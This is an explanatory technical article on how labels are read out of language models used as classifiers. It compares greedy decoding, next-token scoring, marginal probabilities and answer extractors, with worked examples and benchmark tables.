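# Reading classification answers from language models: greedy decoding, the next token and later positions

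## How a text generator is used as a classifier

Text classification is the task of assigning a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative". A conventional classifier has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output. A large language model instead computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and software around it uses those probabilities to generate text. Getting a class from the model requires a further rule, called a readout, that turns its probabilities or its text into one label. Two readouts can produce different labels from the same model on the same review, so measured accuracy depends on both the model and the readout.

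### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. Its vocabulary V is the list of all the tokens it can use. Given the tokens x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the model assigns every token in V a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one. Getting this next-token distribution takes one run of the model. To find the probability of a longer text y₁ … yₘ after an input x, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, multiply the steps:

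P(y₁ … yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks one token from the model's next-token distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Greedy decoding is simple: it picks the most probable token at each step, so in principle it gives the same text on every repetition. It does not always find the most probable text, because each choice is only locally the best one, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods. For example, if a model gives "a" a probability of 0.40 and "good" 0.30 after "All in all, the film was", greedy decoding picks "a". If the most probable token after "a" has a probability of 0.20, the two tokens together have a probability of 0.08. The sequence "good" and then a full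 stop, with a probability of 0.90 for the full stop, would have reached 0.27, but greedy decoding ruled it out by picking "a" first.

Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so repetitions give different texts. A temperature T sets how random the draw is. Before it outputs probabilities, the network computes a raw score uᵢ for each token i (a logit), and the temperature divides these scores:

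P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

With three tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5 the first token's probability rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also limit which tokens can be sampled. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Each generated text is one generation path, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length.

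### One film review and two rules

A model might be asked to classify the review "I laughed from start to finish and would see it again tomorrow" using the label set C = {positive, negative}. In zero-shot classification, the model gets no labelled examples, only the review and usually some wording around it. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Next Token*, tried 38 such wordings on IMDb film reviews. Most follow the review with an unfinished sentence, such as "All in all, the film was", and one adds nothing.

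A class name such as "positive" may be an unlikely way to finish a prompt, so each class needs a label word, a word or token that stands for it in the readout. Qian and colleagues used "good" and "bad". If the prompt names the options, the class names themselves can be the label words, as with Xiao and Zhu's "positive", "negative" and "neutral". A single token is convenient because each output position holds one token. Longer class names are split into several tokens, and according to Qian and colleagues, multiplying the probabilities of those tokens often gives unreliable scores. Some researchers instead add up the probabilities of several words for the same class, such as "good" and "positive", but then someone has to choose the words for every new task.

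The most common readout in zero-shot work is next-token scoring. It compares the label words at the place directly after the prompt. With x = (x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) as the prompt, and c as the label word of a class, the rule is

ĉ = argmax over c ∈ C of P(xₙ = c | x)

This method assumes that the probability of the label word as the next token is a reasonable proxy for the probability of the class. It compares only the label words and ignores all other tokens. If "bad" has a probability of 0.05 in the example above, the result is "positive" by 0.30 to 0.05, and the 0.40 probability of "a" does not affect it.

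The alternative, generate-and-parse, lets the loop run for m tokens and looks for a label in the result:

ĉ = the element of {xₙ, xₙ₊₁, …, xₙ₊ₘ₋₁} ∩ C

This intersection may not have exactly one element, because the text may contain neither label word or both. A working system therefore needs an extractor, which is a rule or a second model that finds the label in the output. In the example, greedy decoding starts with "a", and the tokens that follow determine whether the text includes "good". Xiao and Zhu warn about this problem and suggest either scoring the label words as the next token or asking in the prompt for only the label.

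Output positions are numbered from 0, so the next token after the prompt, xₙ, is at position 0 and xₙ₊ᵢ is at position i. In the continuation "a very good film", the label word "good" is at position 2. Next-token scoring has a fixed readout position, 0, and considers every label word there. Generate-and-parse accepts a label at any position, but only in the one continuation that the model generates. An evaluator can also write the opening words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Those words then belong to the prompt, and position 0 is the first token after them.

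The benchmarks MMLU and GSM8K come up often in work on readouts. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions with four options each, so the letters A to D serve as label words. GSM8K contains thousands of word problems in school mathematics. Its answers are numbers rather than labels from a fixed set, and it is relevant to classification only because researchers have used it to study extraction and decoding.

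### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

The token at position 0 depends heavily on how developers trained the model. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It continues whatever text it gets, so an unfinished sentence such as "All in all, the film was" suits it well. It may respond to a direct question with an answer or with a second question, as on an exam paper.

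An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on instructions paired with the desired replies. According to Xiao and Zhu, this stage uses only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if they are good, while the first stage uses billions or trillions of tokens. In one of their examples, the instruction is to say whether a sentence is grammatically correct, and the desired output is "Yes".

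Such a model usually takes its input in a chat template, a fixed layout in which special marker tokens separate the messages and show the role of each sender. In OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, the developer's instructions have the role "system" or "developer", the person's message has "user", and the model's reply has "assistant". The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so position 0 is the first token of the reply. Many replies open with a phrase like "The sentiment of this review is", which puts the label several positions later.

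A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Developers usually train this behaviour with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its attempt at a problem ends in the correct answer. Because the reasoning comes first, position 0 holds the first token of the reasoning. Scoring "good" against "bad" at that position compares two words that the model was very unlikely to write there.

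A model family can contain more than one type of model. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a fully open family in which the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, starts from Olmo 3 Base. Google's Gemma 4 has one set of weights with a switch for reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL comes as separate Instruct and Thinking models with different weights, and the Thinking model's reasoning cannot be turned off, according to *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026). Comparing direct with reasoned answers therefore changes only the mode on Gemma 4, but changes the model as well on Qwen3-VL.

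### What each readout costs and needs

Model runs are a convenient measure of computation, since each written token takes one. Qian and colleagues found that a model wrote an average of 28 tokens before reaching an answer on IMDb reviews, and the average ranged from 26 to 47 across their seven datasets. They cut off any text that reached 50 tokens without a label, so replies of unlimited length would have taken more runs. A vote among three texts takes three times as many runs, or 84 on IMDb, while next-token scoring takes one. The gap in computing time is smaller than the gap in runs, because the first run processes the whole prompt, and later runs can reuse that work and process one new token each.

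The access a readout needs to the model's output matters as much as the compute it uses. Some readouts need only the generated text, others need the probabilities of the few most likely tokens at a position, and a few need the probabilities of all tokens there. The run counts in brackets are the IMDb averages.

| Readout | How it arrives at a label | Model runs per input | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
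| Generate-and-parse | Write a reply and extract the label from it | One per written token (28) | Text only |
| Next-token scoring | Compare the label words at position 0 | 1 | Top token probabilities if they include the label words, otherwise all probabilities |
| Prefilling | Supply the opening of the reply, then score the next token or parse a few tokens | 1 for scoring, otherwise one per written token | Control over the start of the reply, plus text or top token probabilities |
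| Majority vote | Sample several replies, parse each and take the commonest label | One per written token of every reply (84 for three) | Text only, with sampling |
| Marginal label probability | Sum a label word's probability at position i over every path that leads there | One per possible prefix, a number exponential in i, so only estimates are practical | All probabilities for the exact sum |
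| Placeholder tokens | Append meaningless tokens to the input and read several positions together | 1, on a slightly longer input | All probabilities, and control over the input tokens |
| Reading after reasoning | Let the model write its working, then parse or score the answer | One per token of working and answer | Text only; top token probabilities for scores |

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can read the probability of every token. OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, so a label word outside those 20 has no visible score. On models that permit it, a caller can still find the highest-scoring label word by adding the same large bonus to the raw score of every label word. Greedy decoding then picks a label word, and because equal bonuses don't change the order of the label words, it picks the one that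 next-token scoring would have chosen. The caller can read this answer from the generated text without seeing any probabilities.

The newest commercial models give developers less access to temperature settings and log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting and returned log-probabilities only when its reasoning effort was set to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists both as unsupported for the current generation and tells developers who had set reasoning to "none" or "minimal" to use "low".

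Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made similar changes. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, its interface for software written to OpenAI's format leaves the log-probability field empty, and any temperature below 1 produces an error from Claude 4.7 onwards. A caller using these models through this interface therefore cannot get greedy decoding by lowering the temperature. On Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning is always on, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended prefilling to skip preambles, but Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to a changelog from the software vendor Agno, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

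An evaluator of GPT-6.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 therefore gets only written text, and can choose only how to ask for it, how to parse it and how many samples to take. Evaluators can still score the next token or read later positions on open-weight models. They can also do this on older commercial models that still return probabilities, but only for the most likely tokens.

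## How greedy text loses the label

Greedy text often lacks a label because the most probable next token in ordinary prose is seldom the name of a class. Qian and colleagues print three greedy outputs from LLaMA2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, with "positive" and "negative" as the classes. The model continued "My ACL paper is accepted. It is" with "a very good paper" (ACL is a computational linguistics conference), and "My legs are broken. I am" with "in a lot of pain". It continued "I had my first job this year. It is" with "a part-time job at a local restaurant", followed by a sentence about being a waitress and then "I like my job very much".

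A person can tell the class from each of the three outputs, but a program that searches them for "good" and "bad" finds a label only in the first, at position 2. "In a lot of pain" is plainly negative but doesn't contain "bad", and the restaurant text has twelve words before "like", the first word that expresses an opinion. Nothing in these outputs suggests that the model got the class wrong.

### Five ways a label goes missing

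The simplest failure is that the label comes late. Two tokens precede "good" in "a very good paper", and a film review might continue with "a film I saw with my sister on a rainy Sunday, and it was good". A late label requires extra model runs, but a program that lets the text run long enough will find it.

"In a lot of pain" expresses the class without using a label word, so the program may find nothing however much of the output it reads. Film reviews often use phrases like this, such as "a joy from start to finish" or "two hours I won't get back", and a longer list of label words would catch only some of them. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) found a related problem in computer security, reported in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*. They asked eight small instruction-tuned models to assign descriptions of threats to 5G networks to one or more of six categories,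 such as spoofing or tampering. Some outputs described the threat or explained the categories without assigning one.

A label word can also appear in text that means something else. "Not good" contains "good", so a search for the bare word returns "positive". In multiple-choice tests, the letter "A" is both an option and an English article. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which starts with a valid option letter and then names a different option. These errors are hard to notice because the program still returns a label, which is scored as an ordinary wrong answer or occasionally as a right one.

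Sometimes the text ends before the label appears. With a limit of two tokens, "a very good paper" is cut to "a very". The model may also produce its end token before any label. Pourhanifeh and colleagues allowed 100 tokens, which is ample for a few category names, but some outputs were still blank or broke off before the classification was complete.

Finally, the model may decline to answer. A reply such as "I can't judge someone's character from one message" contains no label, and generating more text is unlikely to add one. Next-token scoring hides refusals because one of the label words always has the highest score. *My Answer is C* (2024) questions the reliability of this scoring, especially on sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. Refusals don't explain the missing labels in the 5G experiment, where none of the eight models openly abstained or wrote that it could not determine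 the category.

Evaluators often group several of these failures together. *TIPS* (2026), for instance, treats empty replies, unfinished reasoning, and missing or conflicting decisions as invalid and counts them all as errors. This is reasonable for scoring a complete system, but it hides the causes, and different causes need different fixes. A higher token limit helps with late labels and truncated text, and extra label words help with paraphrases. Neither helps with "not good" or a refusal, and a higher limit can create false matches because a longer text has more places where "good" can appear in another sense.

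### A worked example

In this invented example, the prompt is a film review followed by "It is", and the label words are "good" for positive and "bad" for negative. At position 0, the model gives "a" a probability of 0.50, "very" 0.20, "bad" 0.05 and "good" 0.04. At position 1, if the previous token was "a", the model gives "film" a probability of 0.35, "good" 0.30 and "bad" 0.02. If it was "very", the model gives "good" 0.40 and "bad" 0.10. No other path gives a label at position 1.

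Multiplying along each path gives the probability of every two-token opening:

| Position 0 | Position 1 | Probability of the path | First label so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | film | 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.175 | none |
| a | good | 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.150 | good |
| a | bad | 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010 | bad |
| a | anything else | 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.165 | none |
| very | good | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.080 | good |
| very | bad | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 | bad |
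| very | anything else | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.100 | none |
| good | anything | 0.040 | good |
| bad | anything | 0.050 | bad |
| any other token | anything | 0.210 | none |

Greedy decoding first picks "a" and then "film", so its text has no label yet. Next-token scoring compares 0.05 for "bad" with 0.04 for "good" and returns "negative".

Both readouts miss most of the probability of "good", which lies one token further on. To collect it, take every possible token v at position 0, and multiply its probability by the probability that the label word c follows it. The sum is the marginal label probability at position 1:

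P(xₙ₊₁ = c | x) = Σᵥ P(xₙ = v | x) × P(xₙ₊₁ = c | x, v)

For "good" this is 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.23. For "bad" it is 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.03. So "good" is almost eight times as probable as "bad" at position 1, although "bad" was slightly more probable at position 0.

A marginal probability is the probability of a token at one position, whatever came before it. The marginal for "good" at position 3 includes the text "bad, not good", even though a program reading from the left would have stopped at "bad". Adding marginals over several positions can therefore count the same text twice. A program that accepts the first label it finds needs the probability that a given label is the first to appear.

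In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) define both quantities for any model that predicts a sequence step by step. They call the step at which a token first occurs its hitting time, τ. The event τ(good) < τ(bad) means that "good" appears before "bad", and it includes every path that contains neither word until "good" appears. These paths don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The probability that "good" has appeared first by position 1 is 0.04 + 0.23 = 0.27, and the same probability for "bad" is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

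The remaining 0.65 belongs to paths that have no label yet, so stopping the sum at a fixed position gives only a lower bound for each label, as Boyd and colleagues point out. "Good" leads by 0.19, but "bad" would overtake it if it came first on paths holding more than 0.42 of that 0.65. That would sharply reverse the pattern in the first two positions, though it remains possible.

Exact sums soon become impossible in practice. GPT-2, one of the models Boyd and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An exact marginal at position 1 requires the model's predictions after every possible first token, and at position 2 it requires them after about 2.5 billion pairs. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the sum, either from a limited number of continuations or, as Qian and colleagues do, with placeholder tokens.

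Even an exact sum only counts words. It adds the path "good" to the positive total whether the text continues with "from start to finish" or "for nothing", and it counts "in a lot of pain" toward neither class. Summing over paths handles labels that come late and removes the dependence on which path the program happened to write, but it doesn't fix the other failures.

### Three maxima that need not agree

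Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, treats a language model as a probability measure on sequences of tokens. All the readouts in the example draw on the same measure, but each looks for the maximum of something else:

- The most probable token at position 0 is the maximum over the whole vocabulary V. In the example it is "a", and greedy decoding writes it.
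- The most probable label word at position 0 is the maximum over the label set C. In the example it is "bad", and next-token scoring returns it.
- The most probable first label over all paths is a maximum over C after summing. In the example, as far as position 1, it is "good".

The most probable token in the vocabulary mostly reflects how sentences usually continue. As Aboulalaâ puts it, "High probability therefore means typical, not correct", and an article is a very typical continuation of "It is". Restricting the comparison to C removes the article, but it also discards the 0.91 of probability on tokens other than the two label words. The remaining comparison covers only answers that begin directly with "good" or "bad", so it gives little information about reviews for which the answer would have continued with "a good" or "very good".

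In the example, "good" has its highest probability, 0.40, after "very", but greedy decoding never picks "very". Even a search for the single most probable text would miss the label, because the best path containing a label, "a good", has probability 0.150, and "a film" has 0.175. "Good" has the larger total, but that total comes from several paths, which such a search does not add up.

A model's most probable first token can rarely be a label even when its highest-scoring label is usually correct. Cappelletti and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, on SciQ, a benchmark of science questions. The most probable first token was a valid option letter on only 2.4% of the questions. When they compared only the option letters, the highest-scoring letter was correct on 97.1%. An evaluator who checked only whether the greedy reply began with the correct letter would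 therefore have measured an accuracy of at most 2.4%.

Comparing the labels at position 0 gives the wrong answer in the invented example but works very well on SciQ. How well it works depends on whether the prompt makes a bare label a natural next token, at least relative to the other labels. On SciQ, a letter was hardly ever the most likely next token, but the letters' ranking relative to each other was still informative. With "good" and "bad" after "It is", the ranking may depend more on which word people tend to use there.

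All three maxima must agree when a label word has a probability above 0.5 at position 0. That word is then both the most probable token and the most probable label word at that position. It is also the most probable first label over all paths, because the paths that start with any other token share less than half of the probability. A prompt that reliably gets a bare label as the reply creates this situation, so the choice of readout hardly matters.

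### What the LLaMA2 measurements show

Qian and colleagues also compared the accuracy of plain generation and next-token scoring on LLaMA2-70B, the larger model in their study. The table shows the results beside the token counts for each dataset. SST-2, IMDb and Amazon contain reviews, ISEAR contains descriptions of emotional experiences, and the other three are for topic classification.

| Dataset | Classes | Average tokens to a label, with a cap of 50 | Accuracy, generation (%) | Accuracy, next-token scoring (%) |
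|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 25.8 | 43.5 | 57.3 |
| ISEAR | 7 | 26.9 | 24.1 | 36.9 |
| IMDb | 2 | 28.0 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Amazon | 2 | 30.8 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 36.1 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| AG News | 4 | 47.0 | 58.6 | 48.2 |
| Average | | 32.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 |

A text without any label counts as 50 in the token counts, so these averages don't show where the label typically appears. An average of 28 could mean that all the texts reach a label at around the 28th token, or that half reach one at the 6th token and the other half never do. These two cases need different fixes, but the average is the same for both.

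Generation scored below 50% on all three review datasets, although guessing between two classes is right about half the time. The most likely explanation is that many of the generated texts contained no label and counted as errors. If, say, 30% of the SST-2 texts had no label and the model was right on 62% of the others, the score would be 43.4%, almost exactly what Qian and colleagues found. Next-token scoring can't lose points this way because it always returns a class. Part of its advantage may therefore come from answering every time, rather than from higher accuracy on the reviews where both methods give an answer.

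The average gap of 6.6 points also comes from an uneven comparison. Qian and colleagues tested generation on only 256 texts per dataset, but next-token scoring on 1,821 to 10,000. For an accuracy near 50%, 256 texts give a standard error of about three points. Prompt wording probably matters more, since generation accuracy on IMDb had a standard deviation of 20.5 points across prompts. Next-token scoring used more than 30 prompts per dataset. Generation may have used only three, because all seven of its accuracies are multiples of 1/768, as three prompts on 256 texts would produce. If so, some of the gap could be due to the choice of prompts.

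AG News reverses the order, with generation ahead by more than ten points even though its generated texts took the longest to reach a label. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also provides evidence against a general ranking. It compares the raw probability of each label with a method that lets the model write freely and then uses a second model to find the label closest in meaning, so a paraphrase can still be matched to a label. Both are scored by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and gives every class equal weight. Averaged over eight datasets, the generated text scored higher with Llama 3.1 8B (40.4 to 30.6) and slightly lower with Mistral 7B (23.7 to 26.0). The result depends on the model and the extractor at least as much as on the choice between text and probabilities.

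### From LLaMA2 to current models

Qian and colleagues used LLaMA2 like a base model, giving it unfinished sentences to continue. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), earlier base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their completions were hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the probabilities of the options instead. The LLaMA2 results are good evidence that the probability of a class can be spread over many continuations while the most probable continuation contains no label. This can happen in any model that writes token by token, but the results give little indication of how often a current instruction-tuned model omits a label when the prompt asks for one.

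The chat template affects whether output is usable, at least in small models. In Pourhanifeh and colleagues' experiment, the three 8-billion-parameter models that had a template gave usable output for every threat when the prompt included it. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.2 3B gave unusable output for three of six threats without the template and for none with it. When the prompt had both the template and a few worked examples, 27% of the same model's sampled outputs were unusable, compared with none of its greedy outputs. Six threats are too few to estimate a rate, and models of this size are well behind current ones, so these figures mainly show that the layout of the prompt can determine whether a label appears at all.

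Late answers are still common. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for only the final answer. The replies still ran past 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions and on 32% of the logic and language questions in the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

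## Extracting the label from generated text

In generate-and-parse, the evaluator chooses a token limit, any other stopping conditions, an extractor, a way to put the extracted string into a standard form (normalisation), and how to count a reply without a label. Each of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same.

### The token limit and the stopping rule

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how the token limit affects Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model answered the 1,319 GSM8K test problems under greedy decoding. Verma changed only the limit and kept the prompts and scoring fixed. The truncation rate is the share of replies that reached the limit.

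| Token limit | Accuracy (%) | Truncation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

An accuracy of 0.08% is one problem out of 1,319. A reader who saw that score without the truncation rate might conclude that the model can't do school mathematics.

A high truncation rate suggests that answers are being lost, but it doesn't measure how many. At 256 tokens only 40.8% of the replies finished, yet 51.55% were scored as correct, so more than a tenth of all replies were cut off and still scored as correct. In some of these the model had probably reached its result and was still writing. In others the extractor may have picked up an intermediate number that happened to be right.

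Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 4,096 made almost no difference in Verma's test. Seven of the 1,319 final answers changed, of which one went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The average reply grew from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because a model stops when it has finished. A high limit therefore adds few tokens on average, although a rare reply that never ends will use all of it.

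Reasoning models need a much higher token limit. When Qwen3-8B was run with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up the whole limit in every reply. Accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 51.55% at the same limit with reasoning off.

When Ariel and colleagues asked models for just a final answer, many wrote more than 16 tokens, even though a one-word label seems to need only a few. Verma recommends testing the token limit on a small separate sample and raising it until almost no answers are cut off and the score has levelled off. The resulting limit holds only for that model, task and prompt.

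The safest stopping rule is to wait for the model's end token. Some programs stop at the first line break to save tokens, but this loses any answer that comes after the break. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 search patterns for finding the chosen letter in replies to multiple-choice questions. Eight of them expect a line break before the letter, as when "The correct answer is:" ends one line and "B" starts the next. A program can also stop as soon as a label word appears, but it will then miss any correction that follows.

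### Three extractors on the same text

In another experiment, Verma generated one set of GSM8K replies with a limit of 512 tokens and scored it with three extractors:

- The last number anywhere in the reply gave 1,192 correct answers, or 90.37%.
- The number after "####", the marker that GSM8K's own solutions put before the final result, gave 1,159, or 87.87%.
- A looser rule gave 720, or 54.59%. It looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, and took the last number only if it found none of these.

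The marker rule missed replies that had their final value elsewhere, for example because the text continued after the marker. The loose rule often picked up intermediate arithmetic. In an invented reply such as "Each box holds 3 × 6 = 18 pens. Four boxes hold 72", a search for an equals sign can return 18. The last number is correct, but the loose rule uses it only if no earlier pattern matches. Adding patterns to an extractor can therefore lower the score, depending on the order in which the program tries them.

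The last-number rule did best on these replies, but it would return 6 if the model added "which is 6 more than last week" after its answer. At 512 tokens, Verma's first experiment gives 92.04% under a rule Verma calls strict, and the second gives 87.87% under the marker rule, so the rules or the replies probably differed.

After extraction, normalisation converts different forms of the same answer to a single form. Without it, an exact-match comparison treats "18", "$18" and "18.0" as three different answers to a school problem. Class labels usually vary in capitals, brackets, full stops and bold type, as in "B", "(b)" and "**B**", and exact match accepts only one of these forms.

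### First label, last label or a judge

For a classifier with named classes, the simplest extractors search the reply for the class names and return either the first or the last one they find. A judge, which may be a person or a language model, reads the whole reply instead. These invented replies to a request to label a film review show where the three disagree:

| Reply | First label found | Last label found | Judge |
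|---|---|---|---|
| "Negative. The jokes fall flat." | negative | negative | negative |
| "This is not a negative review." | negative | negative | positive |
| "Positive at first glance, but the praise is sarcastic, so negative." | positive | negative | negative |
| "Negative. A positive review would have praised the acting." | negative | positive | negative |
| "The writer enjoyed every minute." | none | none | positive |
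| "It could be positive or negative." | positive | negative | no valid answer |

Taking the last label in the text works when the model revises its answer, but fails when an explanation after the answer mentions another label. Taking the first label avoids that error but misses revisions. Both rules can misread a negated label, such as "not positive". Requiring a closing line such as "Label: negative" removes most of the ambiguity, as long as the model writes it.

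The judge does better here because it interprets the text, but interpretation can also introduce errors. An answer such as "The writer enjoyed every minute" names no class, so the judge has to infer one. If the judge is also given the review, it may classify the review instead of the answer and record that label as the tested model's.

### Search patterns and fine-tuned extractors

Molfese and colleagues compared extractors with human readers. They ran eight instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, using greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. Four annotators read a sample of 1,000 replies without seeing the correct answers. For each reply, they recorded the letter the model gave as its final answer or marked the reply as having no valid answer.

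The program tried the 18 search patterns (regular expressions) in a fixed order and kept the first match. The alternative was xFinder, two language models fine-tuned to extract answers, with 500 million and 8 billion parameters. Each model takes the question, the options and the reply, and returns a letter or "no valid answer". The table gives agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 100 when two readers always agree.

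| Prompt | Patterns and annotators | xFinder (8B) and annotators | Annotators with each other | No pattern matched (%) | Accuracy by patterns (%) | Accuracy by xFinder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 5.5 | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| Reasoning, then "Answer: [label]" | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 | 8.2 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| "Answer: [label]" only | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 0.6 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
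| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 60.3 | 60.7 |

Almost any extractor works when the prompt fixes the form of the answer. When models write freely, both extractors perform worse but human readers do almost as well as before, so the information is still in the text.

The choice of extractor also affects conclusions about prompts. With the patterns, accuracy was almost the same whether the models reasoned first or gave only the answer (57.6% and 57.7%). With xFinder, reasoning added 2.3 points. For Mistral-7B, reasoning lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 53.0% with the patterns but left it almost unchanged with xFinder (58.1% and 58.0%), so the apparent drop came from the patterns.

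Fixed patterns can also return the wrong letter. As printed, one of the 18 matches any capital letter after "Answer: ", so it would extract B from "Answer: Both of these". In one question that Molfese and colleagues reproduce, "Both of these" is option C.

The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies, and half of these came from the reasoning prompt. Of the 58, 23 contradicted themselves, 15 hit the token limit, 12 didn't address the options, 6 were refusals, and 2 attached the wrong letter to an option, as in "The capital of France is A. Paris" when option A is Berlin.

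xFinder's main fault was to return a letter for replies like these. To measure this, Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose conclusion contradicts their reasoning and 1,000 that argue for several options. The larger xFinder marked only 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of the multiple answers as invalid. The first figure is partly a matter of definition. One real reply explains that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ends "Answer: B. Africa". Many users of a classifier would accept the last line as the model's answer, and count it as wrong.

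A more serious problem is that xFinder sometimes answers the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it replies that listed the options and said the correct one was easy to identify, without naming it. With one such wording, the larger xFinder model returned a letter for 58.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. An evaluator using this extractor could credit a weak model with correct answers that xFinder supplied.

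Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, replace the option letters with identical dashes, ask the model to write out its chosen answer, and use a sentence-similarity model to select the option closest to it in meaning. Across 13 models and five benchmarks, moving the correct option changed accuracy about a third as much as it did with letters, and average accuracy fell only slightly. The method tolerates paraphrase, but it returns an option even when the model refuses to answer. It may also confuse an option with its negation, since "not positive" and "positive" share most of their wording.

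### Parsing failures and matching errors

A judge can decide whether a reply is correct by comparing it with a reference answer, without extracting a label. This works for measuring accuracy, but not for classifying new reviews, which have no reference answer.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, used judges to find where search patterns go wrong. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks and asked each model to end with "Final answer: X". A pattern captured whatever followed the colon, and a matching rule compared it with the reference answer. They treated the verdicts of another language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, as ground truth because it agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 replies.

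A parsing failure occurs when the pattern finds no answer. Llama-3 1B, for example, correctly explained an abbreviation from a passage but never wrote "Final answer". A matching error occurs when the pattern captures an answer but comparing it with the reference gives the wrong result. Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and put its answer, 45, inside a typesetting command for a box, and the rule failed to match this to the reference answer, 45. The table shows how many points each type of error added to or subtracted from a model's accuracy.

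| Model | Task | Total change | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Llama-3 1B | Multiple choice | −0.9 | −2.6 | +1.7 |

Llama-3 70B often left out the requested ending, so a different prompt or a more flexible pattern could recover its answers. Gemma-3 27B wrote the ending every time but lost points because its answers were wordier than the references. The positive figure for Llama-3 1B means matching errors gave it credit for wrong answers.

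These errors affect some models more than others, so they change the rankings. On multiple choice, Qwen-3 32B fell by an average of 17.6 places among the 36 models, while Gemma-3 4B, which lost almost nothing, rose by 6.2. A ranking based on the patterns would have reflected how the models format answers more than what they know.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then trained their own judge, a small encoder with 210 million parameters. An encoder of this kind assigns a class to a text without generating anything. They trained it on about a million combinations of question, reply and reference, with verdicts from Nemotron. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which different methods gave the same verdict as Nemotron. MATH contains competition problems, and CoQA contains questions about a passage.

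| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and matching rule | 88.1 | 94.4 | 73.3 | 67.0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, general model | 50.2 | 71.2 | 58.7 | 75.2 |
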